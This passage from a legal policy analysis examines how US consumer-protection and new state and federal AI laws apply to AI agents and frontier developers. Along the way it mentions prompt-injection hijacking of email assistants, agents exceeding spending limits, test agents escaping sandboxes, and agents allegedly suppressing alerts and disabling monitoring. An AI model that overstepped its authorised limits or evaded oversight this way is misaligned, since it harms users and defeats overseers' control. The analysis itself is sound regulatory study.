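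### Failures that regulators may never hear about

A penalty cannot deter a company that expects nobody to find out. Regulators learn of many ordinary breaches because companies must report them by law, but every state's notification law concerns personal information. Most cover a name combined with something like a Social Security or financial account number. In Vaaler and Greenwood's list of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, 33 laws apply when someone acquires the information, 14 when someone gains access to it, and four when misuse has happened or is a risk. New York has since added access to its law. Thirty of the 51 laws have an exception for breaches that cause no harm, and the company usually decides whether a breach qualifies.

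Many agent failures expose no such information. The table applies the usual rules to the email assistant and to a developer's test.

| Failure | Does a notification law apply? |
|---|---|
| A hijacked assistant forwards bank statements to a stranger | Probably, if they show names and account numbers, although the data left through the user's own account |
| The assistant books a $900 room against a $400 limit | No |
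| A hijacked assistant sends $4,000 to a thief | Not if only money moved |
| The assistant breaks into a hotel's booking system | The hotel may have to notify its guests, but the assistant's maker usually does not |
| A test agent escapes its sandbox and reaches nobody's records | No |

The hotel example shows a gap in notification laws that matters for outsiders. These laws place the duty to notify on the organization that holds the data, because legislators pictured the intruder as an unknown criminal. When the intruder is a known company's agent, that company generally owes no notice for records it never held, so the break-in may go unreported if the victim does not notice it. Most notification laws would probably not cover many of the losses of control that OpenAI allegedly admitted to California. Some newer laws specific to AI require reports of certain incidents.

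The FTC depends on these notices too. The agency says its order requires Illuminate to tell it about a breach only when the company has told another government body, so an event that triggers no notice elsewhere would not have to be reported to the FTC either.

Investigators learn of some violations from complaints, employees, journalists and security researchers. The FTC added more than 9.2 million reports to its complaint database in fiscal 2025, including reports of unwanted calls. But a person who finds an unexpected $900 charge might report a billing dispute with a hotel, and the report wouldn't show that an agent had ignored its spending limit. If the company running the agent kept logs, they would show this, but an investigator would need some other reason to ask for them.

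## How do federal policy and new AI laws change these powers?

Federal policy has so far left Section 5 and the state UDAP laws in place. The biggest changes in 2026 are that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will, and that California requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report some serious incidents. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in 2027. Several bills are before Congress, but none is law.

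### What the FTC's AI cases have been about

Since 2024 the FTC has mostly used these powers against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do or how much money buyers would make. The case closest to AI agents is the one against Air AI, which sold small businesses a sales tool sometimes called Odin. The company said the tool could hold long phone calls in a human-sounding voice and "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications." According to DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025), it also claimed that Odin was better than human sales staff. The FTC alleged in August 2025 that the software often could not place a call, schedule an appointment or take down an email address. Buyers had to write out an answer to every likely question in advance. Some reportedly lost as much as $250,000.

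DLA Piper counted the FTC's case against Air AI as the agency's twelfth over exaggerated AI claims since 2024, and possibly the first consumer protection case about the marketing of an AI agent. Seven of the twelve involved business opportunities or coaching. The March 2026 settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but Air AI and its owners owe only $50,000 because they could not pay the full amount. The settlement bans them from selling business opportunities and making false claims. None of the terms the FTC listed concerns security.

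An agent that really could act in 5,000 applications would hold many logins, which a hijacker could use to do a lot of damage. The FTC had no reason to examine that risk because it alleged that the tool barely worked.

No published FTC order appears to deal with the security of an AI agent. The closest is the Illusory order, which requires the company to be able to pause systems that make irrevocable transfers, but the programs in that case followed fixed rules. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic could produce the first order on AI agent security.

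### The proposed statement on hidden steering

On July 1, 2026, the FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to issue a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). With this proposal, the FTC turned to how companies design their AI, after largely pursuing deceptive claims about what AI can do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

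AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems, and the FTC treats this as a promise, partly implied, that the systems aim for the best answer they can manage. As evidence that customers rely on that promise, the proposal cites one developer's finding that people accept AI output without checking it more than 90% of the time, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. The FTC therefore argues that a company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal is likely to mislead customers, whatever its motive. Reed Smith (2026) lists profit, a wish to shape public opinion and compliance with state law among the motives the FTC had in mind. A company can avoid a charge of deception by telling users clearly and repeatedly what else the system is designed to do, though boilerplate would probably not be enough.

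This theory could apply to some agents. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a developer can use instructions hidden from the user to make a shopping agent favor retailers that share revenue. If the email assistant's seller did this with hotels, a user who asked for the best room under $400 would get the room whose hotel paid the highest commission. The seller's failure to disclose this would look like an ordinary deceptive omission.

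The proposal does much less for security, because an attacker steers a hijacked agent. The FTC would also not act against mistakes that come from real technical limits, although a company that overstated its system's accuracy could still face a deception charge (Spencer Fane, 2026). In comments led by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), 21 attorneys general warned against a blanket exemption for such errors. They wrote that as the technology improves, developers may be able to prevent errors that they now cannot, and leaving them in place would become a design choice. Leaving an agent open to prompt injection could also become a design choice if strong defenses became cheap.

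The most disputed part of the proposal concerns preemption, the principle that federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. The FTC argued that Colorado's AI act, which was meant to prevent discriminatory outcomes, could pressure companies into distorting their systems' answers. It contended that Section 5 preempts a state law that forces a company to deceive its customers. The FTC acknowledged that Colorado had repealed and replaced the act in May.

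This argument has a gap because, if a clear disclosure cures the deception, a company can obey both the state and the FTC by making that disclosure, an option Steptoe identifies. A direct conflict would remain only if the state also forbade the disclosure. Otherwise, the FTC would have to persuade a court that the state law defeats the purpose of Section 5.

The 21 attorneys general also argued that an agency cannot displace state law with a policy statement, because that decision belongs to Congress or to a court interpreting its laws. They are probably right. The FTC conceded that the FTC Act contains no express preemption, and BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) points out that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The attorneys general agreed with the FTC that AI companies may have to answer for their public claims.

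The libertarian Cato Institute shared the FTC's concern about state laws and free speech but urged the agency to use Section 5 with restraint. The digital rights group EFF, writing with two allies, called the proposal an unconstitutional attempt to regulate lawful speech. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, was more sympathetic and considered undisclosed objectives a consumer protection problem. He thought parts of the proposal rested on settled Section 5 principles, though others departed from them. The comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

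### Could Washington block state enforcement?

Nothing in force today stops an attorney general from using a general UDAP law against an AI company. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), targets state laws written for AI. It gave the FTC 90 days to explain when Section 5 preempts state laws that require changes to AI's "truthful outputs". The agency took more than six months to propose its explanation.

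The order also told the Justice Department to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list the most onerous of those laws, and made states with laws on the list ineligible for some federal broadband money. It directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. Such a standard would threaten the new state reporting laws much more than it would threaten a UDAP case.

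An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to convince a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. That would be hard with a UDAP statute, which applies to car dealers and dentists as well as AI companies. States have enforced these statutes alongside the FTC for decades.

A particular remedy could be easier to challenge than the law behind it. Arkansas wants a pause on OpenAI's advanced model testing, but OpenAI is based in California. The company could argue that Arkansas was regulating conduct in another state, which is one of the objections to state AI laws in the order. A penalty for misleading people in Arkansas would be much harder to challenge. The claims about teenagers in the October suits may be harder still, since the order directed the advisers drafting a federal bill to leave state child safety protections alone.

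Congress could preempt state laws, which the order cannot do. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, reported in June, would preempt some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's preemption clause as focused on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. UDAP laws would probably survive under that wording, although OpenAI could argue that a lawsuit over how it tests its models in effect regulates their development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but thought its sweeping preemption made it "net-negative as written."

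By December that approach had lost support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three leading bills on advanced AI and finds that none would preempt stronger state laws. It calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

### Who controls the FTC after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The FTC Act allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for cause, such as neglect of duty, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. The commission typically had five members, three from the president's party and two from the other, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and Slaughter's challenge reached the Supreme Court.

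On June 29, 2026, the court ruled 6 to 3 against her and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts held that the Constitution places all executive power in one president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the officials who exercise it. He rejected the 1935 court's view that the FTC's work resembled that of a legislature or a court, reasoning that the agency exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, sues in the government's name and decides cases in-house. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice. On the same day, the court let Federal Reserve governors keep their for-cause removal protection.

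The ruling leaves Section 5, the unfairness test and existing consent orders unchanged, but a commissioner can now lose their job for backing a case the president opposes. This could make the agency more lenient or harsher toward AI companies, depending on what the president wants. Even before the ruling, the FTC had dropped its order against Rytr in a review the White House requested. Three months after the ruling, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

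The Consumer Federation of America complained in its July *CFA Letter to FTC Regarding Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that the steering proposal undermined the FTC's credibility as an independent agency. The FTC had lost its independence, in the traditional legal sense, a month earlier.

The loss of the minority members also makes the FTC's settlements harder to learn from. The votes on Air AI, Illuminate and the steering proposal were all 2–0. A dissent is one of the few places where a commissioner publicly explains what is wrong with a complaint, and Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case later became the agency's position. Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority before the FTC acts, since the Supreme Court has never questioned procedural rules of that general kind. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could slow the agency or stop it from acting.

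The decision does not affect state attorneys general, so a company that expects leniency from the FTC still has to consider 51 other enforcers, counting the District of Columbia.

### What the state AI laws add

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act apply to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) is the main source for this comparison of the laws' terms.

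| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in early December 2026? | Yes, since January 2026 | No, due to start in January 2027 | No, starts in January 2027, with safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk "catastrophic" | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
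| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

These laws fix several weaknesses of case-by-case enforcement. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. In Illinois, breaking the plan is itself a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general would not have to show that the plan influenced any customer. The need to show such influence makes it difficult to use OpenAI's statements about its sandbox in a deception case.

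The Illinois law also covers models that a developer uses internally. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the plan must address the risks from these models, and every three months the developer must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of those risks. OpenAI could not avoid such a duty by arguing that an internal test is not trade or commerce.

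The yearly audit in Illinois would come before anything has gone wrong, whereas the FTC normally gets an outside assessor into a company only after a breach and a settlement. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on AI, has also told developers of frontier models to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, a year before the Illinois requirement begins.

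The duty to report incidents covers only a few of the failures that regulators would otherwise never hear about. The Illinois definition of a critical safety incident, which Morrison Foerster reproduces, closely follows California's. Most of the definition requires a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, which for property means more than $1 billion in damage. The $186 million drained from Nomad's bridge is far below that threshold. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

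The Hugging Face intrusion probably does not meet this definition. The test was meant to measure hacking, so a state could argue that OpenAI did not intend to provoke an escape from the sandbox. But nobody was hurt, and OpenAI could say that a break-in at a model-sharing site did not make a catastrophe more likely. The agents that suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring inside OpenAI fit the wording better. California's law was in force in July, yet neither claim in the state's suit against OpenAI depends on an AI-specific duty. The law may have required OpenAI to report few or none of the more than 80 losses of control that California says the company has admitted.

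An email assistant that loses each user a few hundred dollars is even further from the threshold. Its seller might not be covered at all, because a company that builds an agent on someone else's model does not train a frontier model. General consumer laws remain the main source of duties for such companies. California's ban on blaming the AI also applies to them, but it adds no duty.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, because developers offer their most advanced models everywhere. Illinois also lets developers satisfy its requirements by following an equivalent federal regime, provided that regime includes independent audits.

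### The bills before Congress

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Four later or narrower proposals address gaps in consumer protection law, but none of the four was in force in early December.

| Proposal | What it would add | Weakness it would remedy | Status |
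|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department that tests advanced models and can block dangerous ones | Enforcement starts only after harm | Introduced in the House in July, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Federal approval before the release of an advanced model | Nobody has to check a product before sale | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for harm to third parties | Internal tests are hidden, and outsiders have no clear claim | Discussion draft |
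| AI AGENT Act | Limited, revocable permissions for consumer agents, and records of what they do | No settled rule covers an agent that exceeds its instructions | Introduced in the Senate |

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act the strongest bills to date. Like the FRONTIER Act, both would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. As introduced, it included independent audits and incident reporting, with requirements that increased with developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

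A licensing system like MONITOR's would let the government give or refuse approval before customers are exposed, a power the FTC does not have. But if approval is needed only for release, licensing would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from an internal test involving an unreleased model. Evaluators stationed inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would have had a better chance of noticing the earlier escapes that California alleges.

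The SAFE AI Act would also do more for outsiders than the other proposals. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so Hugging Face would not need to show that it was a consumer or that anyone had misled it. However, the act's sponsors have not formally introduced it, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is the only one of the four written for products like the email assistant. According to The Regulatory Review, it would require such agents to keep records of their actions and to work under documented user permission that is limited in scope and can be withdrawn. For example, a user who authorized one hotel booking under $400 would not have authorized a $900 room or the forwarding of bank statements, and the records would show which limit applied.

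Like other defenses against prompt injection, the limit would be reliable only if software outside the model enforced it. Even then, a hidden instruction could make the agent send a permitted $380 payment to the wrong hotel.

The AI AGENT Act would also have NIST identify standards for how agents prove who they are to online platforms. Amazon complained that Meta's Muse did not identify itself, and a common standard would let a store tell an agent from a person. It would not settle whether the store could then turn the agent away, which the courts are still considering in Amazon's case against Perplexity.
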